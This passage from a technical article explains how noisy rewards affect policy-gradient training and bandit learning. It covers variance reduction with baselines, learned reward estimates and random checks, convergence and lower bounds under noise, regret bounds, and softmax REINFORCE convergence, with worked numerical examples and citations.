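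In the two-action example at p = 0.5, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 475 rollouts (about 48 of them checked) without the subtraction and 225 (about 23 checked) with it. Checking every output would take 25 checks without a baseline, or a single check with a baseline of 0.5.

So random checking does not reduce the number of checks here. Leaving the unchecked outputs out of the average would be better than giving them a reward of 0. It would take about 250 rollouts and 25 checks without a baseline. It would also be unbiased, because every output is equally likely to be checked.

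Reweighting is useful when some outputs are more likely to be checked than others, for example because a developer focuses on unusual ones. Leaving out the unchecked outputs would then bias the gradient. Dividing each checked reward by its probability of being checked avoids this bias, provided every output has some chance of being checked.

### Learned reward estimates

Another way to reduce noise is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions instead of the individual readings. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration with neural networks in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that in a small task, where the estimate is the average of N readings of the same transition, the variance of the reward falls by a factor of N.

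They then added noise to the rewards in four simulated robot tasks and a set of Atari games. For the robot tasks, they trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and compared average rewards over ten runs per setting. The learned estimate improved results on all four tasks at every level of normally distributed, zero-mean noise, but made them 7.6% worse on average when there was no noise.

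The Atari results, from three runs per setting, varied more between games. The standard method here was A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm, and the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.4:

| Game | A2C, no noise | Learned estimate, no noise | A2C, strongest noise | Learned estimate, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 252 | 271 | 7 | 210 |
| Qbert | 4,540 | 4,639 | 413 | 2,905 |
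| Seaquest | 1,381 | 993 | 163 | 321 |
| Pong | 10.0 | 9.9 | −20.5 | −20.3 |

The estimate preserved most of the Breakout score but did not help in Pong, where both methods performed about as badly as random play. Romoff and colleagues also replaced rewards with 0 at random in the robot tasks. The estimate gave little or no average benefit when 60% to 80% of rewards were replaced, but helped at 90% or more.

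A learned estimate of each action's reward contains no more information than the readings it was computed from. Its advantage is that the readings can be reused in later updates, as long as the rewards themselves do not change. In the two-action example, if we average 100 readings of each action, with noise of ±2, and compute the gradient from the two averages, the standard error is 0.07. This is the same as for REINFORCE with 200 rollouts and a baseline of 0.5.

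Using an estimate risks systematic error, because every rollout that takes the same action receives the same wrong prediction, and a larger batch does not average the error out. Prediction models also tend to miss some of the factors that determine the reward. Romoff and colleagues point out that some of the robot tasks penalise large forces on the motors, and an estimate that does not take the action as an input may fail to learn this penalty. In the two-action example, an estimate that ignores the action would predict 0.5 for both actions, and the gradient would be zero.

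Occasional exact checks can correct this bias. Let r̂ be the predicted reward and q the probability of checking an output. An unchecked output receives r̂, and a checked one receives

r̂ + (checked reward − r̂) / q

The average is the true reward however bad the prediction is, if the checks are unbiased and the decision to check doesn't depend on their results. Ben-Gal and Tong prove this for estimates of how much each language model in a team contributes to a shared reward. If a check has variance σ² and the prediction is off by η, the variance of the corrected reward is

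(σ² + η²)/q − η²

With exact checks and q = 0.1, this equals 9η². For an output whose reward is 1, predicting 0 gives the variance of 9 found above, predicting 0.5 gives 2.25, and a prediction that is off by 0.1 gives 0.09. If the predictions for both actions are off by 0.1, reaching a standard error of 0.05 without a baseline takes 34 rollouts and about 3 checks, compared with 25 checks when every output is checked.

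Ben-Gal and Tong also derive how to spread the checks for a given budget. The best probability of making a check is proportional to the size of the score times √(σ² + η²), divided by the square root of the cost of the check, up to a maximum of 1. Nobody knows σ² + η² in advance, so they estimated it from a pilot round of checks. In a test on logged answers to school mathematics problems, with a quarter of the budget needed to check everything, including the cost of the pilot, this reduced the error of the corrected estimates to 24% of that from uniform checking.

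A similar correction works for whole rollouts. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) combines a few rollouts from an accurate simulator with many from a less accurate one that needs less compute. The less accurate rollouts reduce the variance without biasing the gradient, and they help more when the two simulators' results are strongly correlated. If the mean of the less accurate estimate is known exactly, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the original variance.

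Some methods accept a little bias to reduce variance. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) covers training on logged data in which the reward of interest is often missing but related secondary rewards are recorded more often. Giving the secondary rewards more weight than the true objective gives them makes the gradient less noisy but biases it towards the wrong goal. The framework chooses the weight by estimating, from the same logged data, how well the resulting policy would do on the true objective.

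## How reward noise slows convergence

Noisier gradient estimates slow training because each update moves θ partly at random. The size of the slowdown depends on the learning rate, the batch size and how close the policy is to an optimum.

### Progress and noise in one step

Stochastic gradient ascent repeatedly adds α times a gradient estimate to θ. Its standard analysis assumes a smooth objective, meaning that the gradients at any two values of θ differ by at most L times the distance between those values.

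Let g be the true gradient and s² the variance of its estimate from a batch of K rollouts. If each rollout has sampling variance V and reward noise adds N, then s² = (V + N)/K. Many papers write σ² for s², but here σ² is the variance of the reward noise alone.

To a first approximation, a step changes the expected reward by the step times g. Smoothness limits the error of this approximation to L/2 times the squared step. The estimate averages g, and its square averages g² + s², so

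average gain ≥ αg² − (L/2)α²(g² + s²)

If α is at most 1/L, this simplifies to

average gain ≥ (α/2)g² − (L/2)α²s²

The first term is progress and the second is a penalty for noise. Halving α halves the progress but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so noisier estimates require smaller steps.

In the two-action example, one step from θ = 0 using one rollout with α = 1 raises the probability of choosing A by 0.061 on average with exact rewards and by 0.049 with noise of ±2. With α = 10, the average increase is 0.247 with exact rewards but only 0.002 with noise. The expected gradient estimate is the same in all four cases.

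### The noise floor

With a fixed learning rate, progress slows as the policy nears an optimum because g shrinks, while the noise penalty generally does not shrink. Once g² falls to about αLs², the formula no longer guarantees any gain, and θ typically fluctuates around the optimum without settling, leaving an error called the noise floor.

Suppose the expected reward is −θ²/2, so the best θ is 0 and the gradient is −θ. Each update multiplies θ by 1 − α and adds α times a random error of variance s². After many updates, the variance of θ stops changing, so it must satisfy

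variance = (1 − α)² × variance + α²s²

which gives a variance of αs²/(2 − α). The typical distance from the best θ is the square root of this. The table also shows how many updates the average θ needs to cover nine tenths of the way to the optimum.

| Learning rate | Variance of the estimate, s² | Updates to cover nine tenths of the way | Typical final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 22 | 0.23 |
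| 0.01 | 1 | 230 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 (ten times the batch) | 22 | 0.07 |

A smaller learning rate and a larger batch lower the floor equally here, but the smaller learning rate takes about ten times as many updates, while the larger batch takes ten times as many rollouts per update. Developers can also start with a high learning rate and reduce it during training, which gives fast early progress and a low floor later.

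A softmax policy, such as the one in the two-action example, has no such floor, because the noise in its gradient estimate shrinks toward zero as the probability of one action approaches 1.

### How many steps training needs

The one-step formula also gives a step count for a whole run. Let D be the difference between the best possible expected reward and the expected reward at the start. The total gain over T steps cannot exceed D, so adding up the formula over all the steps gives

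average squared gradient ≤ 2D/(αT) + αLs²

The first term shrinks as training continues, while the second is the noise floor. To bring the average gradient size down to ε, we can choose α so that the floor is at most ε²/2, and then train until the first term is also at most ε²/2. The following number of steps is enough:

4DL/ε² + 8DLs²/ε⁴

The first term remains even with exact gradients, and noise adds the second. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) gives the same rate without these constants. For REINFORCE, *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) also gives a count that grows as 1/ε⁴.

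With ε = 0.1 and DL = 1, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation of the estimate, s | Exact-gradient term | Noise term | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 20,000 | 20,400 |
| 1 | 400 | 80,000 | 80,400 |
| 2 | 400 | 320,000 | 320,400 |

Doubling the noise's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the total number of steps. Doubling it from 1 to 2 almost exactly quadruples the total, because noise accounts for nearly all the steps at that level. Halving ε would multiply the noise term by 16.

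Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the number of rollouts. If the variance s² of a one-rollout estimate is 1, training with one rollout per step takes 80,400 steps. With 100 rollouts per step, s² falls to 0.01 and training takes 1,200 steps, which use 120,000 rollouts. The larger batch is still faster if the rollouts can run in parallel.

A small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. In the two-action example, the gradient p(1 − p) is below 0.1 when p is above 0.89 or below 0.11, so a policy that nearly always picks the worse action would also meet the target. Paczolay and colleagues point out that without further assumptions about the objective, an algorithm can be expected to reach a local optimum at best.

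### Whether a better algorithm could avoid this cost

The number of steps given by the formula is enough, and Arjevani and colleagues proved that in the worst case it is also necessary, up to a constant factor. They showed that for some smooth objectives, any algorithm that learns about the objective through unbiased gradient estimates with variance at most s² needs at least a constant times DLs²/ε⁴ estimates.

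The proof uses an objective whose parameters the algorithm has to find in sequence. Each exact gradient reveals at most one new parameter, and the gradient's norm stays above ε until the algorithm has found about DL/ε² of them. Arjevani and colleagues then add noise only to the gradient component for the next parameter in the sequence. That component is usually zero, but with probability about ε²/s² it is nonzero and scaled up to keep the average correct. Finding each parameter now takes about s²/ε² gradient estimates, so the total is about DLs²/ε⁴.

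In convex problems, where every local optimum is a global one, noise only adds a term to the number of samples needed. Arjevani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this term is of order s²/ε², about as many samples as it takes to estimate a single gradient to within ε.

The hard case relies on rare, large errors. With s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the next parameter shows up in about one of every 100 estimates, with a reading of about 10. The proof therefore does not cover estimates whose error never exceeds s. Limiting the error this way is a stricter condition than limiting its variance, as *Complexity Lower Bounds of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms for Non-convex Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains. Arjevani and colleagues wrote in the published version of *Lower bounds for non-convex stochastic optimization* that extending the proof to such estimates seemed difficult.

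Policy-gradient training also differs from this setting because the algorithm has access to states and actions as well as gradient estimates, and could use them to learn faster. Paczolay and colleagues prove the 1/ε⁴ lower bound for a model closer to reinforcement learning, in which the learner observes rewards and scores but not states or actions, and the rewards may also depend directly on θ. They state that the bound does not apply directly to ordinary reinforcement learning, so it is evidence, but not proof, that REINFORCE's rate is hard to beat.

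An algorithm can converge faster by using each rollout to estimate the gradient at two nearby policies. It occasionally computes a precise gradient from a large batch, then tracks how the gradient changes from one policy to the next. Both estimates use the same rollout and the same noisy rewards, so most of their random error, including the error from reward noise, cancels in the difference. The number of samples needed then grows as 1/ε³, which is the best possible rate in the models that Arjevani et al. and Paczolay et al. study.

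The rollout comes from one policy and has to be reweighted for the other, and the weights can have infinite variance. This happens, for example, in reweighting from one normal distribution to another with the same mean and a standard deviation at least √2 times as large. Paczolay and colleagues avoid this with defensive importance sampling, which draws from a mixture of the two policies so that no weight gets too large. They say earlier methods of this type brought only modest improvements over REINFORCE in experiments.

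### When reward noise costs little

Reward noise raises the variance of a one-rollout gradient estimate from V to V + N. This multiplies the noise term in the step count by 1 + N/V, the same ratio that determines the effective sample size. If N is a tenth of V, training needs at most 10% more steps.

Suppose a language model gets 50% of its answers to a prompt right, and the baseline is its average reward. A 0/1 reward then has a variance of 0.25. If the size of the score is unrelated to the reward, N/V is roughly σ² divided by this variance:

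| Standard deviation of the reward noise | Increase in the noise term |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 5 times |
| 2 | 17 times |

Small errors slow convergence almost not at all here, but each doubling of large errors nearly quadruples the slowdown. The size at which errors start to matter depends on how much the true rewards vary. If the model gets 99% of its answers right, the variance of the true reward is only about 0.01, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to double the noise term.

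### The noise-to-signal ratio

The same noise matters more when the true gradient is small, so variance alone does not show how useful a gradient estimate is. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Roberts and Tedrake (2008) split an update into a part along the true gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the average squared size of the first part divided by that of the second.

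They studied weight perturbation, an algorithm that adds small random changes to the parameters, measures the effect on performance, and moves the parameters accordingly. With normally distributed changes, it is a form of REINFORCE. For d parameters and exact measurements, the ratio is 3/(d − 1). With measurement noise, it becomes

(φ + 3) / [(d − 1)(φ + 1)]

If the baseline is exact, φ is the variance of the measurement noise divided by the variance in performance that the random changes cause. With 11 parameters, the ratio is 0.3 without noise, 0.2 when φ is 1, and close to 0.1 when φ is very large.

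At that point the algorithm is moving at random. The ratio stays above zero because it squares the part of each step that lies along the gradient, so a step in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the right direction. Roberts and Tedrake also show that larger random changes reduce φ because they have a greater effect on performance. But if the changes are too large, the measurements no longer reflect the gradient at the current θ.

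The noise-to-signal ratio of Han and Yang instead divides the variance of a one-rollout estimate by the squared size of the true gradient. This ratio determines how large a step the algorithm can afford. In the one-step formula, the learning rate with the highest guaranteed gain is

α = 1 / [L(1 + ratio/K)]

In the two-action example with noise of ±2 and no baseline, the ratio is 17 at p = 0.5. With one rollout per step, the formula gives a best learning rate that is 1/18 of the rate for exact gradients, and the guaranteed gain falls by the same factor.

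Han and Yang derive exact formulas for the ratio in control tasks where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the policy draws each action from a normal distribution. In one-step tasks, once the actions vary much less than the starting states, the ratio is roughly proportional to the variance of the starting states divided by the variance of the actions. Halving the standard deviation of the actions therefore roughly quadruples the ratio.

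They also prove that the best policy in these tasks has no randomness, so the ratio can grow without limit as a policy approaches it. The ratio typically rose when they computed it along training runs, but they did not prove that it must. Ascent with exact gradients converged smoothly in their linear example, but two algorithms that used sampled gradients began to oscillate.

In another task, a single inaccurate step near the optimum sharply reduced the randomness of the actions. This raised the ratio further, and the policy collapsed. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, while exact gradients prevented it. Han and Yang prove a related result for a simplified update whose noise variance grows at least as fast as 1/x² as the parameter x approaches zero. For any chosen distance, one step has some chance of taking x beyond it if x starts close enough to zero. They leave open a general theory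 of how the ratio relates to instability.

The rewards in these experiments were exact, and reward noise would probably make the problem harder to fix. Han and Yang show that an exact baseline can keep the variance from growing without limit as the actions become less random, but a baseline with a persistent error may not. Reward noise acts like a persistent error that no baseline can predict. A bonus for keeping the actions random could still help, because the best policy would then retain some randomness and the ratio would stay finite at that policy.

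These results also make the step counts above less reliable, because those counts assume one limit on the variance for all values of θ. Fazla, Kaya and colleagues write in *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (2026) that this assumption often fails in practice, including in neural network training. They study a weaker condition that lets the variance grow with the square of a distance in parameter space.

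### Noise with infinite variance

Noise can average to zero and still have infinite variance. Suppose the possible errors are ±2, ±4, ±8 and so on, with both signs equally likely, and each size is 0.35 times as likely as the one before. The average size of the error is finite, because each size contributes 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 times as much to the average as the previous one. But the average squared error is infinite, because each size contributes 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 times as much as the previous one.

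The expected gradient is still correct with this noise, but s² is infinite, so the noise penalty and the step count above no longer give useful limits. A larger batch does not make the variance finite.

Researchers call such noise heavy-tailed. *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (Fradin, Sadiev and colleagues, 2026) describes it by a power q between 1 and 2 for which the average of |error|^q is finite. When q = 2, the noise has finite variance, and lower values of q allow more extreme errors.

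The cost of training rises quickly as q falls. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Stochastic $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves a lower bound in which noise multiplies the number of samples by about

(noise scale / ε)^(q/(q − 1))

With a noise scale of 1 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 100 when q = 2 and 1,000 when q = 1.5. Doubling the noise scale multiplies the factor by 4 when q = 2 and by 8 when q = 1.5. An algorithm that averages a batch of gradients and then takes a step of fixed length achieves the same rate, because the fixed length prevents any single error from causing a very large step.

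Plain stochastic gradient methods lack this protection. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) constructs an objective on which one rare, large error pushes the parameter over a barrier and onto a constant slope. The gradient then stays the same size for the rest of the run, even if every later estimate is exact.

A common safeguard is clipping, which caps the size of the gradient estimate. This limits the variance but can introduce bias. In the earlier two-action example at p = 0.5, where the error is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1, clipping each rollout's estimate to between −1 and 1 reduces the variance from 2.31 to 0.16, while the expected gradient falls only from 0.25 to 0.225.

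Clipping can also reverse the expected gradient. Suppose B's reward is exact, while A's error is −2 with probability 0.9 and +18 with probability 0.1. A's observed reward is then usually −1 and occasionally 19, which still averages 1. The same clipping removes most of the effect of the rare high rewards and changes the expected gradient from 0.25 to −0.175. Training would then favour B, even though the reward noise averages to zero.

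## What reward noise costs any learner in a bandit problem

Reward noise sets a minimum on how much reward any algorithm loses while learning, whether or not it uses gradients. Bandit problems are the simplest setting for calculating this loss. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one of k arms and sees its reward with noise of variance σ².

Regret compares the arms' true average rewards, so a reward that is high by chance does not lower it. Each worse arm contributes its gap Δ from the best arm times the expected number of times the learner picks it. Noise therefore adds to regret only by making the learner pick worse arms more often. The formulas below assume normally distributed noise unless stated otherwise, and heavy-tailed noise can cause more regret.

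### Telling two arms apart

Suppose the learner pulls each of two arms m times and compares the averages. Each average has a variance of σ²/m, so their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/m). For the gap to be twice that size, m must be

8(σ/Δ)²

The comparison then favours the wrong arm 2.3% of the time. With Δ = 0.1, reaching that error rate takes 200 pulls of each arm if σ is 0.5 and 3,200 if σ is 2. With 200 pulls of each arm at σ = 2, the comparison is wrong 31% of the time.

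No test can avoid the factor (σ/Δ)². In *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits*, Jamieson considers samples with variance 1 and mean either 0 or Δ. Any rule that identifies the mean with error probability below δ needs at least 2 log(1/(4δ))/Δ² samples, where log is the natural logarithm.

For other noise levels, we can divide all the rewards by σ. The noise then has variance 1 and the gap becomes Δ/σ, so the minimum is 2(σ/Δ)² log(1/(4δ)) samples. For an error probability of 5% and a gap of 0.1, the minimum is about 80 samples at σ = 0.5 and 1,290 at σ = 2.

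### From pulls to regret

A learner that settles on the wrong arm loses Δ in every remaining round, or up to nΔ in total. An error probability of 1/n keeps the expected loss from such mistakes to about Δ. The error probability falls exponentially with the number of pulls, so reaching 1/n takes a number of pulls proportional to log n.

Jamieson analyses a learner that pulls each arm about 8(σ/Δ)² log(4n) times and then keeps the one with the higher average. Each pull of the worse arm costs Δ, which cancels one of the two factors of Δ in the denominator. The regret is therefore at most about

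Δ + 8σ² log(4n)/Δ

Unlike this learner, upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms don't need to know the gap in advance. They add a margin to each arm's average reward and pick the arm with the highest total. An arm's margin shrinks as the arm gets more pulls.

### The Lai-Robbins bound

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on how fast regret must grow. For two arms with normally distributed rewards of known variance, regret grows at least as fast as

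2σ² log(n)/Δ

when n is large. With more arms, each worse arm adds a term of this form. The bound applies to any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of n, whatever the arms' average rewards. This condition excludes a learner that always picks the first arm, which has no regret if that arm is the best but loses Δ in every round if it is not.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that B is worse than A by Δ. The learner can rule out that B is slightly better only by pulling B, because pulls of A give no information about B's mean. Each reading of B adds Δ²/(2σ²) on average to the log-likelihood ratio between the two possibilities, and this ratio must reach about log n to cut the chance of error to about 1/n. The learner therefore needs about 2(σ/Δ)² log n readings of B, and loses Δ in expected reward on each.

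With Δ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the formula gives:

| σ | (σ/Δ)² | Pulls of the worse arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 576 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 2,303 | 230 |
| 2 | 400 | 9,210 | 921 |

Quadrupling σ multiplies the regret by 16. For comparison, picking arms at random would lose 5,000.

The formula describes growth over long runs and is not a minimum for every n. With σ = 2 and n = 1,000 it gives 553, but a learner that always picked the worse arm would lose only 100. Jamieson notes that UCB with a suitable margin achieves the bound over long runs, including the constant 2.

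### The worst case

The Lai-Robbins formula grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks, but regret can never exceed nΔ. Ignoring the logarithm, the two expressions are about equal when Δ is σ/√n, which makes the regret about nΔ, or σ√n. This gap is roughly the hardest, because each mistake loses less reward when the gap is smaller, and the arms are easier to tell apart when it is larger.

With k arms, the learner can give each arm only n/k pulls on average. The hardest gap grows to about σ√(k/n), and the worst-case regret to about

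σ√(kn)

When the gap is fixed, regret scales with σ² because noise changes only the number of times the learner pulls the worse arms. In the worst case, the hardest gap also grows in proportion to σ, so regret, which scales with σ² divided by the gap, grows only in proportion to σ. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 raises the hardest gap from about 0.0016 to 0.0063, and worst-case regret rises by a factor of 4 instead of 16.

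For every algorithm, including policy gradient, there is some set of arms on which its regret is at least σ√((k − 1)n)/27, according to the bound in Jamieson's notes after the same rescaling. Lattimore (2015) reports in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that a UCB variant called MOSS matches this rate up to a constant, while standard UCB has an extra factor of √(log n). MOSS can do worse than standard UCB when the gaps are unequal, but Lattimore's example needed 1,000 arms and a billion rounds to show a significant difference.

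Lattimore also asked whether a learner could do better by favouring one arm, such as a company's existing strategy. If σ is 1 and the worst-case regret when that arm is best is B, then the worst-case regret when another arm is best must be at least of order nk/B. Reducing B to a tenth of √(kn) therefore raises the worst-case regret when another arm is best to roughly ten times √(kn).

### When there is no noise

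If the rewards are exact, one pull of each arm is enough to find the best one, as *On the Precise Asymptotics and Refined Regret of the Variance-Aware UCB Algorithm* (2024) notes. The regret is then the sum of the gaps, which is 0.1 in the two-arm example, and does not grow with the length of the run. Lattimore points out that his lower bound, which assumes normally distributed noise, does not hold in this case.

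A learner benefits from low noise only if it knows or detects that the noise is low. If a UCB algorithm uses the margin √(2 log(n)/pulls), which suits σ = 1, but the rewards are exact, it would still pull the worse arm in the example about 1,700 times, for a regret of about 170, because the margin depends only on the number of pulls. Variance-aware algorithms avoid this by estimating the noise from the rewards they observe.

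For normally distributed rewards of unknown variance, the lower bound rises to

2Δ log(n)/log(1 + Δ²/σ²)

In the example, this gives 59 instead of 58 at σ = 0.5, and about 0.5 instead of 0.02 at σ = 0.01. Having to estimate the variance therefore adds very little when the noise is large compared with the gap.

### When the best arm depends on the context

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before each choice, such as a user's profile, and the best action depends on that context. The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, one of which gives the true average reward of every action in every context.

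Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?*, studied how regret depends on Λ, the sum of the noise variances over all rounds. If the noise is constant, Λ is σ²n, and √(kΛ) is the familiar σ√(kn). It was tempting to expect regret to shrink with Λ until only a small term depending on the number of actions was left. Jia and colleagues proved that this is false in general. In the worst case, regret is at least of order

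√(min(k, d) × Λ) + d

as long as d is at most √(kn). Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how long the candidate functions can keep the learner uncertain. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of context-action pairs in which candidates that nearly agree on all the earlier pairs can still disagree on the next.

The second term, d, remains even if every reward is exact. In the construction behind it, a default action gives a reward of 0.5 in every context. Any other action gives 0 in almost every context but might give 1 in a single one, and the learner can find out only by trying it there. With 50 contexts and 10 non-default actions, there are 500 combinations to try. With exact rewards, the learner needs to try each combination only once, but each failure usually loses 0.5 relative to the default, so a full search loses about 250.

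How much noise hurts a learner also depends on whether the size of the noise can respond to the learner's choice. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the number of candidates, and assumes that k is at most d and that the lower bounds are below √(kn).

| When the noise variance is set | Lower bound | Regret achieved by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action, and announced to the learner | √(kΛ) + d | √(kΛ) + d |
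| After the action | √(dΛ) + d | d√Λ + d |

Jia and colleagues left open whether a learner could match the first row without knowing the variance in advance.

More precise results exist when the average reward is a linear function of an action's features. Let d now be the number of features. *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm that does not require the variances as input and has regret of order d√Λ + d, up to logarithmic factors. Without noise, only the d term remains, because the learner still has to work out one coefficient for each feature.

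He and Gu (2025), in *Variance-Dependent Regret Lower Bounds for Contextual Bandits*, proved that this is close to the best possible. For any sequence of noise levels fixed in advance, there is a problem on which every algorithm has regret of at least order d√Λ/log n. The result requires the total variance Λ to be at least 1 + 384d². With five features, that minimum is 9,601, which takes about 38,400 rounds to reach when σ = 0.5. The proof groups rounds with similar noise levels and gives each group its own features, so that what an algorithm learns in low-noise rounds doesn't help it in noisy ones.

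This proof works only if the available actions change between rounds. If they stay the same and the first d rounds are noise-free, the learner can test d suitable actions, calculate the reward of all the others and make no further mistakes. Later noise then adds no regret, however large Λ becomes.

### Choosing among feedback sources

A learner can sometimes choose who or what measures the reward. For example, several raters may be available, some more consistent than others. Anand, Luo and Saha (2026), in *One Good Source is All You Need*, study a learner that picks both an arm and a feedback source in each round, without knowing how noisy any source is. They assume that:

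- the noise from every source is bounded and averages to zero;
- its variance depends on the source but not on the arm; and
- each round gives one reading, at the same price from every source.

The SOAR algorithm first takes a fixed number of readings from every source on a single arm and drops the sources that are clearly noisier than the best. After some further initial readings, it repeatedly picks the arm with the highest plausible average reward and the source with the lowest plausible variance. Apart from logarithmic factors and the regret added during start-up, its regret grows at the same rate as that of a learner that knew from the beginning which source was least noisy.

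Suppose there are ten sources, one with σ = 0.5 and nine with σ = 2. Picking a source at random each round gives an average variance of 3.625. With Δ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the Lai-Robbins formula then gives a regret of about 835, compared with 58 for the best source alone. Part of the difference comes from weighting all readings equally. A learner that knew the variances could weight each reading by the inverse of its variance, which would lower the effective variance to 1.6 and the regret to about 370.

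Another simple approach is to find the best source first and then compare the arms. Anand and colleagues show that this can waste many rounds when the sources are almost equally noisy, because the learner is looking for a difference that hardly matters.

SOAR's start-up phase can also add a lot of regret. If the noise in this example never exceeds 2 in size, its formula requires about 9,000 readings per source to guarantee with 95% confidence that the nine noisy sources are dropped. The phase would then take up about 91,000 of the 100,000 rounds, all on one arm. If that is the worse arm, the regret from this phase alone would be about 9,100, far more than from picking sources at random. The start-up phase matters less in much longer runs with smaller gaps, where the arms take far more pulls to tell apart.

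Anand and colleagues also tested SOAR on film ratings. The arms were 500 films and the sources were 15 reviewers who had rated all of them. SOAR soon relied mainly on the reviewer with the lowest variance, and had substantially lower regret than both simple approaches. However, Anand and colleagues measured each reviewer's noise by the variance of their ratings, and simulated rewards with the correct average for each film. A real reviewer who gave every film three stars would have zero variance but provide no information.

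The guarantee therefore depends on the zero-mean assumption. In the two-arm example, suppose the least noisy source always overrates the worse arm by 0.2. That arm then looks better by 0.1, and a learner that relies on this source loses 0.1 of reward in nearly every round, or almost 10,000 in total. With unbiased sources at σ = 2, it would have lost about 920.

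## What policy gradient does in a noisy bandit

The lower bounds on regret above apply to every algorithm, but policy gradient's regret can be much higher. Unlike UCB, policy gradient doesn't track each arm's average reward or add a margin for uncertainty. Its main setting is the learning rate, and reward noise limits how large that can safely be.

### The softmax update

With k arms, the usual policy gives each arm its own parameter θ(a) and chooses arm a with probability

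p(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all arms b)

This is called a softmax policy. The parameters normally start at zero, so each arm starts with probability 1/k. After each choice, REINFORCE takes the observed reward Y and

- adds α(1 − p(a))Y to the parameter of the chosen arm a; and
- subtracts αp(b)Y from the parameter of every other arm b.

Averaged over the choice of arm and the noise, the parameter of arm a changes by

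α × p(a) × (r(a) − average reward of the policy)

Arms that are better than the policy's average therefore gain and the others lose, but the factor p(a) makes the change small for arms the policy rarely chooses. The gradient is zero for any policy that always chooses the same arm, even the worst one, because p(a) is zero for the other arms and r(a) equals the average for the chosen arm. As Mei and colleagues point out, a guarantee that the gradient approaches zero is therefore very weak in a bandit.

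A softmax policy never becomes deterministic, but it can get close enough that learning becomes very slow. Suppose there are two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradients are exact. If the better arm starts with a probability of 0.01, it takes about 5,400 updates to reach 0.5. If it starts at 0.001, it takes about 51,000.

Mei and colleagues saw long plateaus of this kind in simulations with ten arms and noise of variance 1, when the best arm started with a probability of 0.02 or 0.03. Subtracting the average of past rewards as a baseline made the results worse. They attribute this to the baseline shrinking the increase when the policy picks the best arm. This explanation is incomplete, because the baseline also shrinks the decreases when the policy picks other arms, and the average update stays the same.

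### Noise that shrinks with the gradient

With a constant learning rate, the noise penalty on each step usually stops progress once the gradient g becomes small. Mei and colleagues proved that under a softmax policy, the penalty shrinks as g does.

In the two-action example, the variance from noise and the true gradient are both proportional to p(1 − p), so the variance is σ²/Δ times the gradient at every p.

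For k arms with rewards between −1 and 1, Mei and colleagues showed that the average squared size of the gradient estimate is at most 8k^(3/2)/Δ² times g, where g is the size of the true gradient and Δ is the smallest difference in mean reward between any two arms. The curvature of the objective is at most 3g. The penalty is proportional to the product of these two quantities, so it shrinks as fast as the progress, which is proportional to g². With a constant learning rate of Δ²/(40k^(3/2)), the expected reward then rises at every step.

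They also proved that at this learning rate the probability of the best arm almost surely approaches 1 (exceptions have probability zero). One reason is that an arm's probability falls no faster than about 1/t after t rounds. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the policy never stops trying any arm.

### A flaw in the regret proof

Mei and colleagues also claimed that regret grows only as log n, but *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in the proof. The bound depends on c, the lowest probability that the best arm has at any point in a run. The proof treats c as independent of how much reward the policy is currently losing, but the runs in which the best arm's probability drops lowest tend to lose the most reward.

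The corrected bound uses the average of 1/p², where p is the best arm's probability, instead of 1 divided by the average of c². Rare runs with a small p therefore affect the bound far more. For example, if p is 0.5 in 99% of runs and 0.001 in the other 1%, then 1 divided by the average of p² is about 4, but the average of 1/p² is about 10,000.

For two arms, Baudry and colleagues proved that the average of 1/p² is at most 4 when the learning rate is small enough, which restores logarithmic regret. They could not extend this correction to more than two arms. The error does not affect the proof that the policy converges to the best arm.

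### Convergence at any constant learning rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Small steps no more*, proved that the policy converges to the best arm at any constant learning rate, however large. They assume that rewards are bounded and that no two arms have the same average reward.

The main step is to show that the policy cannot choose only one arm from some point on. Suppose it did. Each choice of that arm moves the parameters by an amount proportional to the total probability of the other arms, and these probabilities would add up to a finite sum over time. Every parameter would then stay bounded, so every arm's probability would stay above some fixed positive level. The policy would therefore keep choosing the other arms, which contradicts the assumption. A longer argument shows that the best arm is among those the policy keeps choosing, and that its probability approaches 1.

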